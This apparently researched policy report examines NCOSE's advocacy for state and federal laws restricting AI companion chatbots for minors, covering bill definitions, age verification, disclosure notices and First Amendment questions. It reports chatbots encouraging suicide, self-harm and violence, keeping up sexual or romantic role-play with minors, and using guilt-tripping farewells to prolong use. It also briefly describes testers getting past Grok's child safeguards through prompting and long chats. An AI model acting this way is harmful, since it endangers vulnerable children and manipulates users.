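# The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and state laws restricting AI companion chatbots for minors

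## What NCOSE is and what its support for state chatbot laws consists of

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is an American advocacy group with an office in Washington, D.C., known mainly for its campaigns against pornography, prostitution and sex trafficking. In 2025 and 2026 it also took up the issue of AI chatbots. It wants legal limits on how chatbots interact with people under 18, and it wants states to remain free to write those limits themselves. NCOSE states this general position clearly in its press statements, but its role in any particular state law is much harder to determine.

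Three New York clergymen founded NCOSE in 1962 as Operation Yorkville, to fight magazines they considered salacious. It became Morality in Media in 1968 and took its present name in 2015. In the standard closing paragraph of press statements such as *Congress Needs to Enact AI Safeguards* (2025), the group describes itself as a non-profit "exposing the links between all forms of sexual exploitation". It includes child sexual abuse, prostitution, sex trafficking and "the public health harms of pornography" among these forms. Outsiders more often call it a conservative anti-pornography organization with roots in the religious right. The sociologist Ronald Weitzer interprets the 2015 name change as modernizing the group's image. No global health agency backs the group's claim that pornography is a public health crisis.

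The two descriptions are compatible. In its only known state testimony on a chatbot bill, NCOSE did not ask first for a ban on sexual content, although the outsiders' description would lead one to expect that.

Haley McNamara, the executive director and chief strategy officer, makes most of NCOSE's public statements on AI. Dani Pinter, the chief legal officer, runs its Law Center, and Eleanor Kennelly Gaetan is its senior adviser for AI and emerging technology. Dawn Hawkins, who led NCOSE for over a decade, has a long statement on chatbots in the record of the US Senate Judiciary Committee's September 16, 2025 hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). By then she was writing as chair of the Digital Childhood Alliance and a director at Clarion AI Partners, so her proposals, including age-gating, are not evidence of NCOSE's position.

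### Which chatbots the laws are about

States word their definitions of a companion chatbot differently. California's SB 243 of 2025 was the first enacted chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Under its definition, as described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), the AI system must have "a natural language interface" and give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes showing humanlike features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

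The definition does not cover an airline's bot that rebooks passengers. The July 2025 text excluded any bot "used only for customer service purposes", and the final version has several exemptions. *Companion chatbots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a customer-service bot from a company called Bland AI that agreed, in a mock call for a dermatology office, to hide from a patient that it was an AI. Even though such a bot deceives people, it would have fallen outside the July definition if it was used only for customer service.

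A role-play character on Replika or Character.AI clearly counts as a companion chatbot. Users choose its personality and can write it a backstory. On Replika, they can pay to make it a partner or spouse. Some companion apps also send messages like "I miss you" to users who have stopped chatting.

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are hard to classify under the bill, and the trade groups opposing it focused on them. TechNet, a technology trade association, and its allies asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a user's social needs, and whether drawing on earlier queries amounts to sustaining a relationship. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that social needs mean the kind of belonging that friends, partners and family provide, so a mock interview would not usually count. But the committee wanted the bill to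 cover general assistants because people become attached to them, and it cited a woman profiled in The New York Times who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

The word "capable" also supports this reading. Read literally, it covers any product that can act as a companion, even when it is being used for something else, unless an exemption applies. It is still uncertain exactly which products count, because the Assembly added exemptions after July and a committee's reading does not bind a court.

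### The cases that brought legislators to the subject

All four official analyses of SB 243 discussed in this section refer to the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. He died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones". His mother sued in federal court in Orlando that October. In her complaint, she describes highly sexualized conversations and says he openly discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot.

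The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reprinted part of the exchange. When the boy spoke of killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that, but on the last night it urged him to "come home" to it. *A Trojan Horse in Congress*, an NCOSE article against a federal ban on state AI laws, opens with a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old boy "to end his own life". This is apparently the same case, but the reprinted messages contain no such instruction. They do show a chatbot keeping up a romance with a suicidal child and never pointing him to help.

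A second suit, from Texas, concerns a 17-year-old boy with autism who withdrew from his family and began to harm himself. One Character.AI chatbot had brought up self-harm as a way to cope with sadness, and another suggested that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, SB 243's author, later pointed to Adam Raine, a California teenager whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to end his life. Raine's case involved a general assistant, which lends some support to the committee's view of the definition.

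On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's rules had let its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The next day, McNamara called on Congress for safeguards and backed a congressional investigation of Meta. The report cannot have started the effort in California, where the Senate had passed SB 243 in June. But it gave campaigners a company's written policy to cite, whereas before they had mostly cited allegations in lawsuits.

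### What kinds of support NCOSE has given

An organization can support a law in several ways, some of which commit it more than others. It can register a position by writing to a committee, whose staff then list it as for or against a numbered bill. It can also testify, which lets it argue about the text and attach conditions to its support. General praise for state laws does not commit it to any specific text. Defending the states' power to legislate commits it to even less, since a state may use that power badly. NCOSE has also endorsed a model bill, a draft that legislators in any state can adapt, which is a different kind of support from these.

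Searches found no registered NCOSE position on a state chatbot bill and only one document of NCOSE testimony, from Maryland. More testimony may exist, because many legislatures do not publish written testimony in an easily searchable form.

NCOSE has given state laws a fair amount of general praise. In a statement of December 10, 2025, NCOSE (2025) urged the Trump administration not to stop state AI laws, and McNamara said that "many states have enacted strong, commonsense laws" without naming any. Her August statement about Meta also mentioned states that had begun to legislate, but did not say which. NCOSE was more specific about an app store law. In March 2025, its *Utah Becomes First State to Pass "App Store Accountability Act"* (2025) commended Utah by name and urged other states to follow. A list of victories on NCOSE's website in June 2026 includes the progress of the GUARD Act, a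 federal chatbot bill, but no state chatbot law.

NCOSE has been most active in defending states' power to pass their own laws. It opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the Trojan horse article and in *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill*. It then opposed a planned executive order and a set of House bills in *The Threat to Erase State AI & Online Safety Laws is Imminent*. Gaetan made a similar objection to a federal app-store bill in NCOSE's *Over 100 Child Protection Organizations Call on Congress* (2026). NCOSE also argues in one article that states are "laboratories of democracy", whose differing laws will teach Congress what works. This argument implies that some of the laws will turn out poorly, so it is not an endorsement of any particular one.

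Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted a model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay. NCOSE is listed as an endorser. The draft covers any automated system that simulates conversation, including the airline's bot. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before its first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether it is a real person. They could not train models on minors' chats or use anyone's chats to target advertising. The draft also treats chatbots as products for liability purposes. It does not require age verification or ban sexual content.

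In EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), Pinter singled out the notices, which she said would protect adults as well as children. By July, when the Consumer Federation of America published *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), legislators had introduced the model bill in seven states, including Maryland. NCOSE is not among the endorsers listed there for the federal version. National Nurses United and Issue One, which had both backed the state model, are also missing, so the list alone is not enough to infer that NCOSE changed its position.

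Searches found no model chatbot bill written by NCOSE. The group previously drafted much of the Utah resolution that called pornography a public health hazard, and fifteen other states adopted mostly identical language. On chatbots, it appears to have endorsed a draft written by others.

### The Maryland testimony

Maryland's HB 952 would regulate companion chatbots as a matter of consumer protection. Sabina Hughes, a policy fellow at NCOSE, set out the group's view for the General Assembly's Economic Matters Committee on March 3, 2026, in *Testimony in Favor of MD H.B. 0952* (Hughes, 2026). Her heading puts NCOSE in favor, which is the closest the group comes to a registered position on a state chatbot bill. She is more careful in her opening, where she offers "conditional support for provisions of HB 0952", and a little later she writes that NCOSE "supports the sentiment" of the bill.

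She praises the requirement that companies tell users they are dealing with a non-human system, and the penalties for non-compliance and risky conduct. She then cites a review by NCOSE's legal counsel and asks the legislature to clarify the text in three areas.

Her main request is that the law classify chatbots as products. People harmed by a chatbot could then sue under established product liability principles. Without this, she argues, companies will keep escaping responsibility for foreseeable harm. It is the only one of her three requests that she repeats in her closing paragraph.

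Hughes also wants limits on the collection of minors' data, because under the bill a company would have to collect data from chats to know whether it must report a conversation to a mental health provider. But a company can hardly notice that a child is in danger without processing what the child writes, and Hughes does not say how her limits would allow for this. A narrower rule might let companies scan chats for danger but forbid them to keep or reuse the results.

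NCOSE states its remaining request, to strengthen parental control, in one line and doesn't explain it. It may have in mind measures like those in the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill it endorsed the next month. In a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), NCOSE praised the bill for its default safeguards for children and for requiring parental consent before a child opens an account.

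Hughes's letter reads as support for the bill with a list of suggested improvements. She never says that NCOSE would oppose the bill, or stop speaking in favor of it, if the committee ignored her suggestions. Much of the list seems to come from the People-First draft, which she cites in a footnote. That draft already treats chatbots as products and restricts the use of minors' data.

EPIC, one of the groups behind that draft, was more critical of the Maryland bill. Three weeks later, it testified that HB 952 needed "significant amendments to be both workable and constitutional" (EPIC, 2026). In its written comments, EPIC objected that the definition of a companion chatbot left out products that do similar harm to minors, and that the exemptions were too broad. Hughes did not object to the definition, although NCOSE had endorsed a model that covers every chatbot.

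She also did not ask for age verification or a ban on sexual content, probably because the Maryland letter follows the People-First draft, which has neither provision. Eight weeks later, NCOSE (2026) was urging Congress to pass the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for chatbots. The letter is weak evidence that NCOSE objects to such rules in state law, and it is no evidence that NCOSE asked Maryland for them.

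### Whether NCOSE backed California's SB 243

NCOSE is not listed as a supporter or opponent of SB 243 in any of four official analyses of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed four supporters for its April 8, 2025, hearing, including Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The second analysis was for the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on July 8. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) listed eight supporters. The last list, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses verified on September 10, named three.

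A group can favor a bill and still be missing from one of these lists. Common Sense Media is on the April 8 and July 15 lists but not the July 8 list. NCOSE's absence from all four probably means that it sent no letter of support, or none that the staff counted, but does not show that it opposed the bill or was indifferent to it. A search also found no NCOSE statement on SB 243.

AB 1064, a second California bill from 2025, went further. As of that April, it would have classified humanlike companion chatbots as prohibited if they were likely to cause a child to form an ongoing emotional attachment. It is unclear whether NCOSE ever took a position on the bill.

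## Age verification and disclosure: the arguments and the objections

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters and would use age assurance to keep them out of adult accounts. In NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), published on October 30, McNamara called on three larger companies to do the same. She argues that chatbots harm minors and that the companies behind them have not stopped the harm on their own. She concludes that "these AI-focused companies must prove their products can be used safely", and that until they do, chatbots should be restricted for minors.

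The conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. American law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but has no similar requirement for publishers or video game studios. McNamara treats chatbots like medicines without giving a reason for doing so.

Her premise about the companies has some support. NCOSE points out that Meta loosened its chatbots' guardrails despite staff warnings, and that an xAI chatbot described itself as a child in NCOSE's own test. Character.AI's announcement is weak evidence that companies act without pressure, because it came after several lawsuits and in the same week that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions.

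NCOSE campaigned for that bill in *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*, but the bill goes further than McNamara's argument. She wants companies to keep minors out until they prove their chatbots are safe, and the GUARD Act gives companies no way to prove this and readmit minors. California's AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was closer to her reasoning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have let minors use companions that were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other high-risk behavior.

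### What the evidence shows about minors

The number that campaigners quote most comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's media group. In the survey, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% were regular users. These figures measure exposure rather than harm, and with use this common, the deaths and hospitalizations in the lawsuits involve a very small share of teenage users, though nobody knows how many milder cases go unreported.

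*Model Legislation* (2025), a case for age limits from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, reports that companion products tested by Common Sense Media gave easy access to harmful information about drugs and weapons and engaged in sexual interactions. NCOSE similarly reports in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* that its staff got past the safeguards of Good Rudi, a Grok character supposedly meant for children. Tests like these show that safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail for a 14-year-old who isn't trying to break them.

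McNamara also cites Harvard researchers, who examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps and found that the chatbots often replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with about 3,300 adults, such messages kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. This is good evidence about how the products work, but keeping people chatting longer does not necessarily harm them. The study also did not test teenagers, who may well be worse at resisting such messages.

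Her remaining research claim is that adults who use romantic or sexual AI tools, especially young men, report more depression and lower life satisfaction. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out an AI partner. Some evidence from adults suggests these tools can help. In a Stanford study mentioned by the Future of Privacy Forum, 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts and, like the Harvard experiments, they are not evidence about 14-year-olds.

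The individual cases are NCOSE's strongest evidence. NCOSE describes Juliana, a 13-year-old who confided in Character.AI chatbots for weeks and told one that she was going to write her suicide letter. NCOSE says the chatbot did not discourage her, refer her to emergency services or tell her to talk to her parents. Her family is suing. In its October statement, NCOSE wrote that minors had "allegedly" died after using chatbots, but it later dropped the qualification and wrote that children had died "after being groomed and sexually abused by AI chatbots".

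Even if every allegation is true, the cases do not show which remedy is best. A working crisis protocol might have helped Juliana as much as an age limit. The evidence shows that some companions have behaved dangerously with some children, but none of it compares minors who use companions with similar minors who don't, so the average effect is unknown. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, is another federal bill that NCOSE supports. It would order a study of how chatbots affect the mental health and real-world social lives of children and teens, which suggests that its sponsors also consider the effect unknown.

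### Three ways to treat a minor

Legislators have mostly chosen among three rules. The first imposes duties on an operator once it knows that a user is a minor, as in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The second requires a parent's consent, as the CHATBOT Act would. The third requires operators to verify every user's age and exclude minors, as in the amended GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). *The SAFE CHAT Act*, written by Lawrence and Morell for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, offers states a model bill with this third rule. NCOSE does not appear to have endorsed the model bill.

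| | Products covered | When the age rule applies | Result for a minor | Can a parent allow use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | When the operator "knows" the user is a minor | Access, with extra notices and safeguards | No parental role |
| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Services whose primary function is an open-ended chatbot | When the operator knows, or circumstances fairly imply it | Under 13, a family account; from 13 to 17, parental consent | Yes |
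| GUARD Act, as amended | AI companions | Before anyone can use an account | No access | No |
| SAFE CHAT model bill | Companion platforms with over 10 million registered users | When a user creates an account | No access | No |

Suppose a 15-year-old girl signs up for a large companion app and says she is 21. In her second week, she mentions a tenth-grade chemistry test and says her mother takes her phone away at 10 p.m.

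Under SB 243, she counts as an adult at first. The operator owes her the protections it owes every user, including a protocol for suicidal users, but not the extra ones for minors. It is unclear whether the chemistry test changes this, because the statute does not define "knows". A court might ask whether anyone at the company was actually aware of her age, which would favor companies that never look for clues. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the answer may depend on AB 1043, another California law that sets up an age assurance framework. If her phone reported her as a minor, the operator would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

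Under the CHATBOT Act, the girl's remark about her chemistry test would carry more weight. Regulators would ask whether "a reasonable and prudent person" would have known her age, and a few such remarks might be enough to show that. The operator would then have to notify a parent and get consent before she could have an account. If her mother consented but did not want a family account, the app would lock its settings at the most protective level. With a family account, her mother could change the settings and read every conversation. But the operator has to notice the clues first, and the girl may give a friend's email address as her mother's.

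Under the GUARD Act, a girl who said she was 21 could not chat at all until the operator had evidence of her age, such as a government ID, bank records, or an age that her phone's operating system or app store had already checked against an ID. But if she used her mother's details and passed the check, the app would class her as an adult. That could also weaken her position under SB 243, since the operator could point to the completed check as proof that it did not know she was a minor. The SAFE CHAT bill has the same weakness, and it protects a platform from liability if it made reasonable efforts.

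A minor turned away by an age check might also go elsewhere. In *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), researchers at New York University describe what happened after Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography. Some users hid their location with a VPN, and others moved to sites that ignored the law. The researchers fear that minors could similarly turn to offshore chatbots or to models that run on their own computers with few safeguards. How many would do so is unknown, and a rule can be worth having even if determined teenagers get around it. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that every minor turned away by an app that checks ages will stop using companions.

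NCOSE supports both federal bills, although they treat parental consent differently. The CHATBOT Act lets parents decide, while the GUARD Act bars minors from companion chatbots even if a parent consents. Congress could pass both, leaving parents to decide only about general assistants, but NCOSE does not explain in its statements why parental consent is enough for one product and not the other. In October, NCOSE went further than either bill and asked companies to end open-ended chats for minors on any chatbot.

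The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day, according to K-12 Dive. Searches found no later Senate floor vote. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act in August, and the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists NCOSE among the bill's supporters. The bill still has to pass the House, which had already passed its own package of online safety bills. Several senators called that package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

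### Privacy, cost and NCOSE's request for less data

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposes both bills. Its main objection to age verification is that companies would have to check adults' ages to identify minors. *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), EFF's letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, notes that hackers have already breached several age verification providers. EFF also argued that many adults would lose access under the amended GUARD Act because they have no current ID or major bank account.

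The amended bill addresses part of this. Operators could collect only the minimum data needed to verify age or comply with the law, could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and could not sell or share it. But they would have to re-verify users periodically. The original bill had the same requirement, and EFF pointed out that a company must then either keep the sensitive data or collect it again. A company could reduce the risk by storing only the result and date of each check, but it would still have to handle users' proof of age every time.

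Lawrence and Morell try to solve the problem by having companies delete identifying information. The Ethics and Public Policy Center tells legislators that the law would require companies to do this once they grant access, but the law's text lets them keep whatever is "necessary for ongoing age verification compliance".

EFF argues that a mandate would entrench the largest companies because only they can afford mass identity checks. It gives no figures, but the effect is plausible. The SAFE CHAT bill avoids this problem by exempting platforms with ten million users or fewer, but the exemption also leaves every small companion app open to children.

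The CHATBOT Act states that it does not require age verification or the collection of new age data. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the Act's vague knowledge standard would still encourage companies to collect more data. That seems right for a cautious company, which would rather check ages than have a regulator decide later that it should have known a user's age.

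NCOSE asked Maryland legislators to limit what companies collect about minors, but in Congress it supports the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to check every user's age to identify minors. The two positions are compatible if someone other than the chatbot company does the check. The bill would let a company rely on an age that an app store or operating system has already verified, and NCOSE has separately supported app store age-verification laws. The chatbot company would then learn little more than that a user is an adult, while Apple or Google would hold the evidence.

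The CHATBOT Act conflicts with the Maryland request more directly. It requires family accounts to give parents a full record of a child's conversations and tools to analyze it. EFF calls this record "a valuable vault of extremely personal information" that would attract hackers and lawyers in civil suits. EFF also calls the record permanent, but the bill as introduced sets no retention period. Companies would still have to keep chats to show them to parents. NCOSE's statement of support, collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, does not mention the stored chats.

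### What minors would lose

EFF first argued that the GUARD Act would cut teenagers off from homework help and even search engines. The sponsors then narrowed the bill to companion chatbots, and EFF acknowledged that this addressed some of its broadest concerns. EFF now gives the examples of an isolated teenager who practices social interaction with a chatbot and a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a younger child. The amended bill would bar both children from using a companion, even if their parents approved.

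It is still uncertain which chatbots count as companions. A chatbot can count if it simulates an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", so a general assistant that comforts a student after a bad day might qualify. The SAFE CHAT bill avoids this problem by excluding general-purpose chatbots, but that means it would not have covered ChatGPT, which Adam Raine was using.

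The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, thinks bans would sacrifice too many benefits. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* describes companions as patient tutors and as company for lonely users at any hour, but acknowledges that children are particularly prone to one-sided attachments. In a later ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The objection is strongest for general assistants, which students use for schoolwork, while ITIF offers no comparable benefit for romantic role-play with a 13-year-old.

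### Notices and reminders

SB 243 relies on disclosure rather than excluding minors as the GUARD Act does. An operator must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must give this notice regardless and, at least every three hours during continuing use, remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must also warn all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

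A 15-year-old who said she was 21 would see the suitability warning but not the three-hour reminders. Even a user known to be a minor might seldom see a reminder, because someone who chats for half an hour, six times a day, may never reach three continuous hours, depending on how courts read "continuing". The hourly notices in the People-First model bill would appear more often.

NCOSE praised the original GUARD Act for requiring periodic reminders to all users that a chatbot is not human. The amended U.S. Senate text requires that notice only at the start of each conversation, and it bars chatbots from denying that they are artificial when a user asks. It requires chatbots to repeat a different notice, that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

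In its articles on the bill, NCOSE cites no study showing that such reminders weaken attachment or shorten use. They may not do much, because the woman who fell in love with ChatGPT presumably knew it was not a person, and a teenager who picks a character from a television series knows that it is fictional. Reminders are more likely to help a young child who mistakes a chatbot for a person, or to interrupt a long session. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report their crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state, but not whether the reminders work.

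Companies could object that a required notice is compelled speech, meaning the government forces them to convey its message. EFF does not make this argument against the GUARD Act's notices; its free speech objections concern access and anonymity. Courts have generally been lenient about short, factual disclosures in commerce, and "this chatbot is not human" is a plain statement of fact. The suitability warning is easier to challenge because it contains a judgment about the product.

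### What the Supreme Court has and has not settled

The outcome of a constitutional challenge to an age limit would depend largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and use the means that restrict speech least, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

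In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, that this power includes requiring age checks, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. The Ethics and Public Policy Center hopes that courts will extend this reasoning to AI companion chatbots.

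That would be a considerable extension. Texas was restricting speech that minors have no right to receive, whereas most conversation with a companion is not sexual. The Court has held that minors have significant First Amendment rights of their own, as EFF reminded the Senate. The Texas formula would also be hard to apply because it depends on whether a third of the content is pornographic, and a chatbot has no fixed library of content to measure, as Tech Policy Press explains.

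The Ethics and Public Policy Center therefore advises states to present their laws as regulating product features, not content. This might work for a ban on unprompted messages, but it is less convincing for the model bill's own definition, which depends partly on whether the chatbot discusses "matters personal to the user", or for the GUARD Act's test of responses that suggest affection. A judge could easily see both as rules about what a chatbot may say. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

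If strict scrutiny applied, the gaps in the evidence would matter a great deal. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. The research on companions has a similar weakness, although California had nothing like the chat logs in the Character.AI lawsuits. SB 243 is less vulnerable to this challenge because it doesn't require adults to prove their age and lets minors use the product.

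## Sexual-content bans and product liability: what the rules would reach

An age limit keeps minors off a companion app, while a ban on sexual content lets them use it but restricts what the chatbot can produce. The ban's effect therefore depends on which conversations its wording covers. Product liability makes a company pay if a defect in its chatbot injures someone, but it doesn't forbid any particular content. NCOSE has supported federal bills that use each of these approaches, and its own objections to sexual chatbots go further than the state rules.

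### What NCOSE objects to

NCOSE objects to sexual and romantic conversations between chatbots and minors, and to sexualized companions that only adults use. Its campaign against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes both objections. In July 2025, xAI added a companion called Ani to its chatbot Grok. Ani is a 22-year-old anime character that strips to its underwear on command. *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that after "minimal testing" by an NCOSE employee, Ani called itself a child and said that being choked aroused it, even though the employee had not yet turned on the character's "spicy" mode.

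NCOSE's brief accounts of the test leave out the prompts and the number of attempts, and the tester was an adult. Sexual role-play with a childlike character is objectionable whoever the user is. Children's access to it is a separate question, on which NCOSE's *The Danger of Grok's New AI Companions* cites the app's 12+ rating in Apple's store and the lack of meaningful age verification. Desmarais quotes a reply from Grok that the explicit mode requires age authentication, but the reply does not address what happened before anyone turned that mode on.

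Other testers produced better evidence about children. The British radio station LBC told Ani that the user was a child, and the character kept flirting, although a child safety setting on the account would have blocked it. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with accounts set to ages 13 to 17. Its *Grok and @grok on X* reports that the supposedly child-friendly Good Rudi began to allow erotic role-play in long conversations. NCOSE (2026) acknowledges that its researcher needed "some prompting" to get a sexually explicit story from the same character. The Common Sense Media result is more worrying because it suggests that a long chat can weaken the safeguards.

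McNamara's complaint about Ani extended beyond children. In The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's pornified AI companion*, she said that the character perpetuates sexual objectification. In April 2026 she added that Grok's chatbots "normalize sexual imagery" and fuel a culture of abuse. In its statement, NCOSE cites no study to support this. It asks xAI to verify ages and remove all sexually graphic content from Grok. None of the state rules below would require xAI to remove that content for adults, because their sexual-content clauses protect only minors.

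### What SB 243 covers

SB 243, as the California Legislature passed it, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take "reasonable measures" to keep its chatbot from generating "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or "directly stating" that the minor should take part in such conduct. The bill uses the definition of that conduct in federal child pornography law, which lists real or simulated intercourse, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and lascivious exhibition of the genitals, but not kissing or ordinary nudity.

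Suppose a 15-year-old boy gives his true age when he signs up for a companion app and starts a text-only romance with one of its characters. At first the character calls him its boyfriend and says it misses him. After a week its messages become suggestive, and after two weeks the role-play is sexually explicit. Eventually the character tells the boy to perform a sexual act himself.

The last message is the only one the clause clearly covers. The explicit role-play contains no pictures, and a scene about two characters does not state that the boy should do anything. It is less clear whether the clause covers hints and questions. The law firm ZwillGen summarizes this part of the clause as covering "encouraging" minors, but a chatbot can encourage a boy for weeks without directly stating that he should act.

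Even the last message would not prove a violation. The operator could argue that its measures were reasonable if it had a well-tested filter that failed once, but not if it had no filter. Much troubling material also falls outside the clause. The messages reprinted from Sewell Setzer's case are romantic text with no instruction of this kind. The story Good Rudi gave NCOSE's researcher about an affair between two young adults would also fall outside the clause, however graphic it was.

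California has since replaced the clause with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law deletes all of SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminders. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". They must do the same for obscene matter. The deletion has no start date of its own, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so California appears to have neither the old duties nor the new ones in force for the first half of 2027.

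Once it applies, Adam's Law will cover the boy's role-play from the first "I miss you". Its obscenity rule would not cover much explicit text, because material is obscene only if it is patently offensive and lacks serious value. This limit matters mainly for sexual stories in which the child takes no part, like the one from Good Rudi.

### How the other bills word it

| | Sexual text | Urging a minor to act | Romance | What the company must do or know |
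|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Not covered | Direct statements only | Not covered | Take reasonable measures for known minors |
| SB 300 (California, not enacted) | Probably covered if explicit | Direct statements only | Not covered | Prevent it for known minors |
| Adam's Law | Covered if obscene | No separate rule | Covered if directed at the child | Take reasonable measures for children |
| HB 2225 (Washington) | "Sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue" | No separate rule | Limits on manipulative techniques that prolong a relationship | Take reasonable measures for known minors, or if the chatbot is directed to minors |
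| GUARD Act offense, as introduced | Covered if the chatbot risks getting minors to describe or simulate sex | "Soliciting, encouraging, or inducing" | Not covered | Liable if it knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it |
| GUARD Act offense, as amended | Covered if erotic | Covered if the chatbot "engages minors in" the conduct | Not covered | Apparently the same mental state |

Senator Padilla tried to tighten SB 243 with SB 300, whose changes appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026). The bill would have removed the word "visual", so that explicit text would probably count, and added "facilitating the exchange of" such material. It would also have removed "institute reasonable measures", leaving a plain duty to prevent the content.

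In the copy of SB 300 in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), the official summary refers to constructive knowledge, meaning that a company should know a user is a minor, but the operative text requires actual knowledge. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the constructive standard in its letter of support, apparently relying on the summary. NCOSE is not among the supporters listed in July or in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), written for a January hearing.

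Washington's law would apply earlier in the boy's conversation than SB 243 would. Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* uses the phrase "suggestive dialogue", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes from the enacted law. The second week of the role-play would probably count. The first week might too, because operators must also act against manipulative techniques. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes these as techniques that lead a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The law would cover a companion aimed at children even if the operator knew nothing about the particular user.

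The GUARD Act would make some of this conduct a federal crime. The bill as introduced, reproduced by BillSponsor, covered companies that offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct. Any capable chatbot poses some risk of this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's amended text instead concerns chatbots that engage minors in the conduct, or "erotically" describe or simulate it to them. The maximum fine rose to $250,000 per offense, from the $100,000 that NCOSE (2026) cited the day before the committee vote.

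The boy's explicit role-play would fit the amended description, but a single conversation would not normally show what the company knew. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that had seen test results like LBC's and changed nothing. The offense does not cover romance without sexual content, which the bill addresses by excluding minors from companion chatbots.

### Sex education, fiction and lawful speech

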